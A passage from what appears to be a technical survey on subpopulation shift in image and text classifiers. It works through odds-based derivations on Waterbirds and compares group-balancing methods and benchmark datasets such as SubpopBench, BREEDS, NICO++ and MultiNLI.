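So it matters how common a group is compared with the other kind of bird on the same background, not how common it is in the whole dataset. For a waterbird on land under spurious correlation, the odds of the true label are 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17. The next table gives the probability of the true label for each group, again for birds whose shape indicates the right label.

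| Group | Even mix | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

These probabilities are correct for the training mix, but they become a problem when the test mix differs or the goal is high worst-group accuracy. A classifier that picks the likelier label gets every bird wrong in the groups where the probability is 0.17, because a misleading shape lowers it further. It gets every bird right in the groups where the probability is 0.99, because even a misleading shape leaves odds of 19/4 in favour of the true label. The best classifier for the training mix therefore uses the background alone under spurious correlation, and always predicts "landbird"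 under class imbalance. Both are right on 95% of the training images but only 50% of an evenly mixed test set. Under attribute imbalance, the classifier uses shape and scores 80% in every group.

In this example, the classifier switches abruptly from shape to background when the background matches the label in more than 80% of training images, because the background is then the more reliable cue. At 75%, the classifier still gives the waterbird on land a 0.57 probability of being a waterbird. With a cue that varied in strength from image to image, accuracy would fall gradually.

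### Why the formula doesn't explain attribute imbalance

The 0.80 in the attribute-imbalance column doesn't depend on the 95% figure. It would be the same if only one image in a thousand showed water, because a background that is equally rare for both kinds of bird doesn't change the odds. Yang and colleagues note that attributes independent of the label drop out of the attribute term.

The lower confidence derived for a rare attribute value appears only if the value is rarer with one label than with the other. Suppose waterbirds outnumber landbirds four to one, 95% of waterbirds are on land, and landbirds are evenly split between land and water. The odds that a bird on water is a waterbird are then 4 × 5/50, a probability of 0.29. But background and label are associated in this case, so the loss of confidence comes from a spurious correlation.

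The calculation uses the exact shares and frequencies, as if the training set were unlimited. If pure attribute imbalance lowers accuracy in practice, the harm must come from learning with few examples, so it should shrink as the dataset grows, even if the mix stays the same. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not change the 0.17 in the other two uneven mixes.

One benchmark result fits this derivation. When Yang and colleagues used balanced data only to train the final classification layer, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance, but did not rise on those dominated by attribute imbalance. This is weak evidence for the derivation, because they had withheld the attribute annotations and so balanced by label, which would not balance the attribute values.

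### When few examples do harm

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the loss on a group as

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ the total number, and $\delta_g$ a floor that more data cannot lower. The size of $\sigma_g$ reflects how much a model can learn only from the group's own examples. If the groups are irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, $\sigma_g$ is zero and the mix doesn't matter.

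A regression example shows what a nonzero $\sigma_g$ can mean. Two groups share the effects of all features, but each has its own intercept, a constant added to every prediction. Examples from both groups help estimate the shared effects, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept. Estimating the intercept adds $1/n_g$ times the noise variance to the group's expected squared error. With 100 examples split 95 to 5, this is 20% of the noise variance in the small group and 1% in the large one. With 10,000 examples in the same ratio, it is 0.2% and 0.01%.

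Rolf and colleagues also built an image dataset that comes close to pure attribute imbalance. The images show birds, horses, planes and cars. The label is whether the subject travels by air or by land, the attribute is whether it is an animal or a vehicle, and both labels are equally common among animals and among vehicles. Their fitted curve gives an error of about 20% on animals when 500 of the 10,000 training images show animals, and about 7% when half do. Vehicle images barely improved accuracy on animals. But in a dataset where the label is whether a person earns over $50,000, the number of women in the training data had little effect on the error for women. Rolf and colleagues caution that many different parameter values fit such curves about equally well.

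Rarity alone thus does not predict the harm. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for what does. They fine-tuned models on training sets of constant size while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. One task was to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. When they varied the shares of red and green digits, accuracy on each colour hardly changed. When they varied the shares of digits below and above five, accuracy on each range dropped sharply as its share fell. Class proportions and starting accuracy were the same in both comparisons. A red 3 has the same shape as a green 3, but a model cannot learn what an 8 looks like from digits below five. (The networks had seen all the groups in an earlier round of training, so even a share of 0% does not mean that a group was entirely new.)

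Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups lie in the network's internal features. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on this distance between the two groups' features among examples with the same label. If two classifiers use the same features but come from different training mixes, their accuracies on group $g$ satisfy

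$$|\text{Acc}'_g - \text{Acc}''_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|,$$

where $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ are the overall accuracies. The proof is short if labels are equally common in both groups. Each classifier's accuracy on the group lies within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy, and the two gaps add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. The bound is loose, though. The measured distance was 0.17 between the digit ranges and about half that between the colours, so the bound would still allow the colour mix to shift accuracy by some 17 points.

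On chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, the effect of a group's share of the fine-tuning data ranged from none to substantial. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. Accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower without training images from that source. Accuracy tended to depend more on the mix when the groups were more separated, but a group's rarity in the earlier training data did not predict this sensitivity. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Only the digit data isolate attribute imbalance, because attributes in the medical and comment data may also be associated with the label.

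A correlation can also arise by chance when a class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all images. The probability that it takes the same value in all $n$ examples of a rare class is $2^{1-n}$, or 1 in 16 for five examples and 1 in 512 for ten. Among a thousand such independent features, about two would take the same value in all ten examples, and a network could learn them as signs of the class.

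Their experiments suggest that the number of rare examples matters as well as the ratio of rare to common ones. They trained networks on two tasks with celebrity portraits and one with tissue slides, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives the model finds. Starting from 100 rare and 1,000 common examples, doubling both classes raised F1 by four to seven points, while tripling only the common class lowered it by two to four points.

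### What the 2026 allocation study found about equal groups

Pan and colleagues found that many unequal training mixes do about as well as equal groups in their mathematical model. The worked example shows why for some of these mixes. In the model, two numbers determine the best linear classifier: the weight $\tau$ on the background relative to the core feature, and a bias $b$ towards one label. Setting both to zero solves the model's equations whenever the labels are equally common and independent of the background. This gives the same classifier as equal groups, with the same 92.1% accuracy, however rare one background is. Like the worked example, this calculation leaves out the error that comes from learning from few examples.

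Tests on trained networks gave similar results. Pan and colleagues tried 343 training mixes on each of four datasets. On a newly generated version of Waterbirds, the best tenth of the mixes reached 95.9% to 96.6% accuracy averaged over the groups, compared with 95.3% for equal groups. With 343 single runs, some will beat equal groups by luck. In three repeated runs, the leading mixes averaged between 95.4% and 96.5%, so their advantage over equal groups was at most about one point.

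Differences were larger when they improved a very uneven dataset step by step, either moving towards equal groups or following the direction in which their model predicted the fastest gain in average accuracy. After 15 steps, following the predicted direction gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and starting mix, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. They chose the three starting mixes because the model predicted a clear difference there, so gains of this size may not be typical.

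A resampling experiment gives an example of a good unequal mix of groups. Only 28 of the 9,000 original images have both the rarer label and the rarer background. Oversampling repeats images from small groups until the dataset has the desired mix.

| Label and background | Original | Equal oversampling | Unequal oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer label, common background | 1,124 | 6,404 | 5,799 |
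| Rarer label, rarer background | 28 | 6,404 | 857 |
| Common label, common background | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 |
| Common label, rarer background | 1,444 | 6,404 | 811 |
| Average accuracy over groups | 76.6% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 37.6% | 36.6% | 54.1% |

The unequal version splits the labels 48 to 52 and puts 87% to 89% of each label on the common background, so it has almost pure attribute imbalance. It did better than equal groups, possibly because equal oversampling makes memorization more likely by repeating each of the 28 images about 229 times, compared with 31 times in the unequal version.

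Pan and colleagues also tried undersampling, which discards images from large groups. Average accuracy was 77.7% with equal groups and 90.1% with an unequal target, but the equal version kept only 112 images and the unequal one 454, so the gain may come from the extra data. (The worst-group accuracy printed for equal undersampling is 83.7%. A worst group cannot exceed the average over groups, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.)

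### Why real datasets mix the types

The pure types require the group shares to be exactly equal in pairs. Changing the size of one group breaks this pattern, and a single scarce group can produce all three types of shift at once. Suppose waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the images and the other three groups 32.5% each. Waterbirds are then 35% of the birds, which is class imbalance, and land is 35% of the backgrounds, which is attribute imbalance. Water appears behind 93% of waterbirds but 50% of landbirds, which is a spurious correlation.

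The scarce group's odds are 4 × 2.5/32.5, which gives a probability of 0.24, while the other groups stay at 0.80 or above. The classifier would score 65% on an evenly mixed test set, compared with 50% when two groups are scarce, as in the first table. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) contains a similar comparison with trained networks. Accuracy averaged over the groups tended to be higher on datasets with one small group than on versions with two, where the correlation was also stronger.

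The Waterbirds training set combines class imbalance with a spurious correlation. It has 62 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land. The class proportions account for a factor of 3.3 in that ratio, and the association between bird and background accounts for a factor of 19. Idrissi and colleagues found very unequal group sizes in all four popular datasets they examined, and very unequal class sizes in three of them.

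### Which correction fits which type

For the worked example, the table shows the lowest probability that any group's true label receives after two common corrections. As before, it covers birds whose shape indicates the right label.

| Training mix | No correction | Equal labels | Four equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
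| Class imbalance | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One scarce group | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

**Class imbalance** can be corrected by reweighting or resampling by label, which needs no attribute annotations. Another option is to train as usual and multiply the model's final odds by the ratio of the class proportions, which is 19 in the example.

**Spurious correlation** calls for balancing the groups. Balancing the labels has no effect here because they are already equal. When one group is scarce, balancing the labels helps that group a little but lowers the probability for landbirds on water from 0.80 to 0.68. This is consistent with the results of Idrissi and colleagues, where worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets was 73.5% with ordinary training, 76.2% with reweighting by label and 78.4% with reweighting by group.

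**Attribute imbalance** can be addressed with more examples of the rare attribute value, or with features that depend less on the attribute. Reweighting gives the existing examples more influence but adds no new ones. Rolf and colleagues found that it helped most when a group was very small, though less than a well-chosen mix of training data did. Reweighting made little difference for random forests on two tabular datasets and made predictions of book ratings worse. Pretraining on a large general image collection can produce better features, and it was the most consistent method in tests by Wiles and colleagues when some attribute values were rare. The findings of Alloula and colleagues suggest prioritising attributes whose groups lie far apart in the network's features when choosing which examples to collect.

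When several types occur together, the formula also suggests a correction that discards fewer images than making all four groups equal. The odds depend only on the ratio of the two labels on the same background, so it is enough to equalize the labels within each background. In the dataset of 9,000 images above, undersampling this way would keep 1,124 images of each label on the common background and 28 of each on the rarer one, for a total of 2,304 images instead of the 112 that four equal groups would leave. The rarer background would still have only 56 images, so a network that needs to learn something specific to that background would need more data with either method.

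## Attribute generalization: groups absent from training

Reweighting and resampling change how much a group's training examples count, so they need at least one example from the group. Matching the test mix of Waterbirds requires giving each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land about 9.5 times its normal weight, because the group makes up 1.2% of the training set and 11.1% of the test set. If the training set held only one such image, its weight would be about 530. With none, there is no image to weight, and the weight itself is undefined because it is the test share divided by a training share of zero.

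### Why absence differs from rarity

Group DRO has the same problem, since a missing group has no training loss for it to minimize. Let $\beta_0$ be the missing groups' share of the test data and $R_0$ the loss on them. The test loss then satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) \le (1-\beta_0)\max_{g\ \text{seen}} R_g(f) + \beta_0 R_0(f).$$

Training on the worst-group loss lowers the first term but does not control $R_0$. Two models with identical losses on every training group can differ completely on a group missing from training.

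Collecting more data in the same proportions does not help when a group is absent from training, because the larger set will have no examples of it either. It can help when a group is only rare. For example, a training set with the same proportions as Waterbirds but ten times as many photographs would include about 560 waterbirds on land, which is enough to learn from.

A model may still do well on a missing group by using what it learned from the other groups, as the experiment with red and green digits suggests. But this success is a by-product of training, and the training loss cannot show whether it has happened.

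### Three kinds of absence

Yang and colleagues define attribute generalization by $P_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for unseen values of $a$. The formula doesn't specify whether this has to hold for every label or only for some, and the datasets they use include both cases, as well as a third that fits the notation badly:

- **Unseen value:** no training image has a foggy background, whatever the bird.
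- **Missing combination:** land backgrounds appear behind landbirds but never behind waterbirds.
- **Unseen subclass:** the training waterbirds are all gulls and mallards, and the test set contains albatrosses.

The comparison of odds from the earlier sections, with its separate factors for core features, attribute and class proportions, shows how these cases differ.

When no training example combines label $y$ with attribute $a$, the numerator of the attribute factor $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})/P(a \mid y', x_{\text{core}})$ is zero. The best classifier for the training mix therefore rules out a waterbird whenever the background is land, unless the shape alone excludes a landbird. In the example with blurred photographs, the probability of the true label was 0.17 when 5% of waterbirds were on land, and it is zero when none are.

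When an attribute value is absent from training, the attribute factor is zero divided by zero, so the training distribution doesn't determine how to classify examples with that value. If no training image shows a bird in fog, a classifier that ignores the background and one that calls every bird in fog a landbird perform equally well on the training data.

An unseen subclass changes the factor for the core features. An albatross differs from a mallard in the features that mark it as a waterbird, so species is unlike background, which can change while the bird stays the same. If species is treated as an attribute with new values in the test data, the assumption of invariant core features holds only if "core" means the features all subclasses share. A model that has seen only gulls and mallards may have learned something narrower.

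### Why a model needs at least two values

As mentioned earlier, Wiles and colleagues require at least two values of the attribute in training, a condition that much work on generalization to new settings does not impose. In symbols:

$$p_{\text{train}}(a = v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a = v) > 0, \qquad |\{u : p_{\text{train}}(a = u) > 0\}| \ge 2.$$

To see why, suppose a linear model recognizes a shape by computing a score $w_c c + w_a a + b$ from a shape cue $c$ and a colour $a$, coded as a number. If every training image has the same colour $a_0$, the colour contributes the constant $w_a a_0$. A change in $b$ can offset any change in $w_a$, so training leaves $w_a$ undetermined. On images of a new colour $a_1$, all scores shift by $w_a(a_1 - a_0)$, which could be anything. If the training data contain two colours, and colour is independent of both the shape cue and the label, a nonzero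 $w_a$ makes the fit worse and training pushes it towards zero.

A model must see at least two values of an attribute in training to learn to ignore it, but two values are not sufficient. If every circle is red and every square is blue, the model can still classify the shapes by colour alone, because each colour occurs with only one label. Even if the model learns to treat red and blue alike, a new colour may activate a feature that was inactive during training and whose weight therefore received no training signal.

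*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind WhyShift) reports experiments that illustrate both limits. One dataset is a version of MetaShift, a collection of photographs of cats and dogs sorted by context. The training cats are on sofas and beds, the training dogs are in one of four pairs of contexts, and all test animals are on shelves, a context absent from training. The distance in the table measures how far the dogs' training contexts are from dogs on shelves.

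| Dogs' training contexts | Training dogs | Distance | ERM's worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, bed | 558 | 0.44 | 78.8% |
| Bag, box | 395 | 0.71 | 75.8% |
| Bench, bike | 512 | 1.12 | 61.9% |
| Boat, surfboard | 777 | 1.43 | 52.6% |

All four versions contain at least three contexts and so meet the condition set by Wiles and colleagues, yet ERM's accuracy varies by 26 points across them. Cats and dogs share a context only in the first version. Among the other three, accuracy still falls as the distance grows. The number of dogs cannot explain this decline, because the hardest version has the most dogs.

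The same paper reports results on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, where the test images combine familiar breeds and backgrounds in new ways. In its three one-to-one versions, each breed has 5,828 training images on a background of its own and 508 on a background that all four share. Giving small groups more weight raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 9.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points, although none of the test groups was in the training data. This is probably because the shared background is evidence that scenery does not determine the breed. Reweighting can therefore help a missing group by giving more weight to other groups that break the correlation.

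The many-to-many versions have no such groups. In the hardest version's training set, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, while corgis and labradors appear on beaches and in snow. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. All the training groups are the same size, so reweighting them changes nothing, and reweighting gets the same scores as ERM on the three versions: 72.9%, 52.7% and 50.7%.

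### New subclasses in BREEDS and Living17

BREEDS tests generalization to unseen subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues built it from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, by grouping similar classes into superclasses. The superclass is the label, and the original classes are its subpopulations. For each superclass, they randomly assigned some subclasses to training and the rest to testing. Both sets come from ImageNet, which limits other differences between training and test images, such as how people collected them.

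The groupings come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that had to be edited by hand for this purpose. WordNet classes umbrellas and roofs together as coverings, though they look nothing alike, and its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats. The edited hierarchy puts categories of similar breadth on the same level and gives each one a single parent.

| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Example of a superclass |
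|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | Mammal |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | Fruit |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | Bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | Fence |

In Living-17 (called Living17 in SubpopBench, the benchmark suite of Yang and colleagues), a model trains on sloth bears and American black bears for the bear class and is tested on brown bears and polar bears. For the ape class, it trains on gibbons and orangutans and is tested on gorillas and chimpanzees. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the benchmark would be easier if close relatives were divided between the training and test sets, and harder if they were kept in the same set.

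This kind of shift is a poor test if people can't see that the new subclasses belong with the old ones, so Santurkar and colleagues tested people on it. Paid annotators saw 20 training images from each of two unnamed superclasses, then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new images showed unseen subclasses. In Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the confidence interval.

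Standard networks lost more than 30% in most cases on the full tasks. To compare them fairly with the annotators, Santurkar and colleagues also tested the best network, a DenseNet-121, on pairs of superclasses. It did much better than the annotators on familiar subclasses and worse on new ones. The comparison is still uneven in one respect, because annotators already knew about gorillas even when the name "ape" was hidden, while the network's training images contained none.

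Part of the accuracy loss came from the networks' final layer. Retraining only that layer on images of the new subclasses raised accuracy considerably, though not to the level of a network trained on them from the start. Changes to the original training helped less. Adversarial training, which adds small worst-case disturbances to the images, and randomly erasing patches raised the share of accuracy retained under the shift by at most a few percentage points. Training on images with altered textures, meant to make networks rely on shape, gave consistently worse results after the final layer was retrained.

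For a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, the test subclasses are absent only from the later training, since they are ImageNet classes themselves.

### Missing combinations in NICO++ and new backgrounds in ImageNetBG

NICO++ began as a benchmark for domain generalization. Yang and colleagues use the part with 60 object classes in six contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water), which gives 360 class-context pairs. They set aside 25 images from each pair for validation and 50 for testing, and use the rest for training. Pairs with fewer than 75 images therefore appear only in the validation and test data. A pair with 76 images contributes one training image, and the largest pair contributes 811. As a result, some combinations are missing from the training set and others are extremely rare.

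Because of this construction, a few test images can determine a method's worst-group score on NICO++. Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 25.0% for one method and 33.3% for two others, each with no variation over three runs. Neither figure is possible with 50 test images, where accuracy changes in steps of two points. The worst groups in those runs must therefore have had fewer than 50 test images, which means they came from pairs missing from training.

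ImageNetBG has nine object classes. Yang and colleagues train on 183,006 original photographs and test on 4,050 images in which the objects have new backgrounds. They count this as attribute generalization because the test backgrounds do not appear in training. However, the original photographs may also contain correlations between objects and scenery, so a low score may not be due only to the unseen backgrounds.

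ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute annotations, so the only available groups are the classes. Reweighting by class gave the same worst-class accuracy as ERM on both datasets (76.8% on ImageNetBG and 27.7% on Living17), as expected when all classes are the same size. Yang and colleagues find no gains from balanced training on this type of shift, partly because the classes in these two datasets are already balanced.

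### Waterbirds with a perfect correlation

If the correlation in Waterbirds rises from 95% to 100%, two of the four groups disappear from the training set. The training set of Waterbirds-100% contains only 1,101 images of waterbirds on water and 3,694 of landbirds on land. The test set still contains all four groups, and half its images belong to the two that are missing from training. Waterbirds-100% is therefore an example of both an extreme spurious correlation and missing combinations.

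A combination can be missing from training even when the correlation is not perfect. If only the waterbirds on land were removed from the Waterbirds training set, 184 landbirds on water would remain, and a classifier that relied on the background alone would get them wrong. Waterbirds-100% has neither group in training, so the same classifier would get every training image right.

Liu, Liu and colleagues ran the same methods on both versions with a ResNet-50. The table shows a selection of their worst-group accuracies.

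| Method | Uses group annotations | 95% version | 100% version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 64.9% | 46.4% | 18.5 |
| JTT | No | 86.4% | 61.3% | 25.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 89.3% | 56.4% | 32.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.2% | 56.5% | 30.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 89.7% | 48.2% | 41.5 |
| SupER | No | 84.4% | 79.7% | 4.7 |

The methods that use group annotations do best on the 95% version, though JTT nearly ties group DRO, and they lose the most on the 100% version. The 100% version's training set has only two groups, one per class, so group reweighting and group DRO can only balance waterbirds against landbirds. JTT trains a first model and then gives more weight to the images it got wrong. In the 95% version, many of these are birds on unusual backgrounds, but the 100% version has no such images in its training set.

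The result for last-layer retraining probably depends on which images are used to retrain the layer. The validation set still contains 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, so a last layer retrained on it would have seen every group. The score of 48.2% therefore suggests that the retraining used the training images. All the methods did benefit from the validation set, because Liu, Liu and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on that set, which includes the groups missing from training.

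The loss of information about birds explains little of the decline. When the same researchers removed the backgrounds from both training and test images, ERM reached 85.6% with the birds of the 95% version and 83.0% with those of the 100% version. This agrees with the earlier experiment on grey backgrounds. However, the two versions are not perfectly matched. CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, scored 41.6% on one and 47.9% on the other without training on either, which suggests that the test images differ.

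### What the training data cannot settle

Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a thought experiment that explains why Waterbirds-100% is so hard. The training images and their labels, 0 and 1, all stay the same, but the task becomes classifying the background. The background is now the core feature and the bird is the spurious one.

Any method that uses only the images and numerical labels must therefore produce the same model for both tasks. When the model classifies a waterbird on land, it is right about either the bird or the background but never both, so its accuracies on the two tasks add up to 100% in each missing group. Its worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 50% on both tasks at once. Only information from outside the training set can favor the intended task, even if that information is just a preference for one kind of feature that happens to suit the task.

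Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) took this information from the task description in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*. Their method, GALS, uses CLIP to find the parts of each image that match a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", and penalizes the classifier for relying on other parts. They report a 15% improvement in worst-group accuracy under a perfect correlation. When Liu, Liu and colleagues ran GALS, it reached 55.0%, nearly nine points above ERM. SupER, the method Liu, Liu and colleagues developed, also starts from CLIP's response to the word "bird", but it separates the network's internal features into those related to birds and the rest, and predicts only from the bird-related features.

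Other methods use examples of what should or should not matter. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses a small set of paired inputs to guide the model away from the background and reports 86.3% on Waterbirds-100%, compared with 56.7% for GALS. It also includes the reversed task of predicting the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses 287 additional images with rough markings of foreground and background to train a detector, which then helps to generate training images of the missing combinations. This approach suits Waterbirds, where the bird can be separated cleanly from the background, but it cannot supply a missing type of animal, such as gorillas when the training images show only gibbons.

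### Subpopulation shift or domain generalization?

Attribute generalization can be called subpopulation shift because the mixture formula still applies, with some training weights equal to zero. Wiles and colleagues treat unseen values as a special case of rare ones, and the difference between the two can be small, as in NICO++. Santurkar and colleagues distinguish their setting, BREEDS, from domain generalization as usually practised, where a model trains on several annotated domains, such as clip art and photographs, and is then tested on another. BREEDS has no domain annotations, and the style of its images stays the same. It also differs from zero-shot learning, in which the classes themselves are new.

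One can use training data to estimate the loss on every test group and minimize the largest only if every group occurs in training, as the WILDS definition of subpopulation shift requires. When a group is missing, success depends on whether something learned from other data carries over to it. This is the central question of domain generalization, which is the case for treating attribute generalization as part of that problem.

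The second argument is stronger for unseen values and unseen subclasses, where a zero weight in the formula gives no information about what the new group looks like. Missing combinations are closer to subpopulation shift, because the model has seen both the label and the attribute value and has to unlearn a correlation between them. The choice of term also affects how researchers measure performance. For Living17, Santurkar and colleagues report average accuracy on the new subclasses, as is usual in domain generalization, while Yang and colleagues report accuracy on the worst of the 17 classes.

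## Which shift each popular dataset tests

Most popular datasets contain more than one type of shift, in different amounts. Yang and colleagues use the sizes of the training groups to measure three of these types. They measure spurious correlation by normalized mutual information, and attribute and class imbalance by normalized entropy. For attribute generalization, they only check whether the test set contains groups that the training set lacks.

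### Entropy and mutual information from group counts

Entropy measures how evenly examples are spread over categories. For the label, it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and a dataset with only one label has an entropy of 0. With $k$ labels, the maximum entropy is $\log_2 k$ bits. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives the normalized entropy, which is 1 for an even split. The same formula applies to attributes.

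In Waterbirds, 76.8% of the training images show landbirds and 23.2% show waterbirds, so the class entropy is 0.768 × 0.381 + 0.232 × 2.107, or 0.78. Land backgrounds make up 74.1% of the images, which gives an attribute entropy of 0.82. Both values are already normalized because the maximum entropy for two categories is 1 bit.

Mutual information compares each group's share with the share it would have if label and attribute were independent:

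$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{y,a} P(y,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(y,a)}{P(y)\,P(a)}.$$

It is zero under independence. The normalized version divides by the average of the two entropies:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(Y)+H(A)}.$$

The next table shows this for Waterbirds and CelebA. For CelebA, *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

| Group | Share | Share if independent | Term in the sum (bits) |
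|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 56.9% | 0.261 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 19.9% | −0.091 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 17.2% | −0.045 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 6.0% | 0.413 |
| **Waterbirds total** | | | **0.538** |
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 49.4% | −0.073 |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 35.7% | 0.084 |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 8.7% | 0.098 |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 6.3% | −0.025 |
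| **CelebA total** | | | **0.084** |

For Waterbirds, the normalized mutual information is 2 × 0.538 / (0.78 + 0.82), or 0.67. For CelebA, which has a class entropy of 0.61 and an attribute entropy of 0.98, it is 2 × 0.084 / (0.61 + 0.98), or 0.11.

Yang and colleagues print entropy in bits but mutual information in nats, which use the natural logarithm, so their mutual information for Waterbirds is 0.37 instead of 0.54 bits. Calculating the normalized value directly from the printed numbers would give 0.46. Their normalized value of 0.67 is correct, because the units cancel when all the terms use the same logarithm.

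### The twelve datasets in SubpopBench

The table lists each dataset's normalized measures and the types of shift that Yang and colleagues say it contains. A higher correlation value means a stronger association between label and attribute, and a lower entropy means a more uneven split.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Correlation | Attribute entropy | Class entropy | Types marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
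| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Sex | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Spurious correlation |
| ImageNetBG | 9 object classes | Not annotated | – | – | 1.00 | Attribute generalization |
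| NICO++ | 60 object classes | 6 contexts | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalization |
| Living17 | 17 animal classes | Not annotated | – | – | 1.00 | Attribute generalization |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation word | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute imbalance |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 8 identities mentioned | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
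| MIMICNotes | Death predicted from clinical notes | Sex | Below 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | Class imbalance |
| MIMIC-CXR | Any finding on a chest X-ray | Race and sex combined | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Attribute imbalance |
| CheXpert | Any finding on a chest X-ray | Race and sex combined | Below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | Hospital | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |

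The marks mostly match the numbers. Every dataset marked for spurious correlation has a correlation of at least 0.11, and every other measured dataset has 0.04 or less. The datasets marked for attribute imbalance are those with an attribute entropy of 0.96 or lower. The exception is class imbalance, where NICO++ is marked with a class entropy of 0.98 but MIMIC-CXR is unmarked at 0.97. The marks don't show how strong a shift is, so Yang and colleagues assign each dataset to its dominant type when they compare methods by type of shift.

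### Why MultiNLI has no mark for spurious correlation

MultiNLI tests whether a model can classify pairs of sentences by whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) lists four such words: "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Models tend to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains one.

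For that reason, researchers usually treat MultiNLI as a spurious-correlation dataset. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) and *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) both do so. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, September 2026) uses it alongside Waterbirds and CelebA as a standard benchmark for the problem. Yang and colleagues mark the dataset only for attribute imbalance, though they too write that negation is highly correlated with the contradiction label.

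The training counts account for this apparent conflict:

| Label | With negation word | Without negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment (the hypothesis follows) | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |

Of the hypotheses with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. But only 7% of hypotheses contain a negation word. For the other 93%, the attribute is little help in predicting the label, and mutual information averages over all examples. Even if every hypothesis with a negation word were a contradiction, with the number of such hypotheses and the class sizes unchanged, the normalized mutual information would be only 0.12, about the same as for CelebA.

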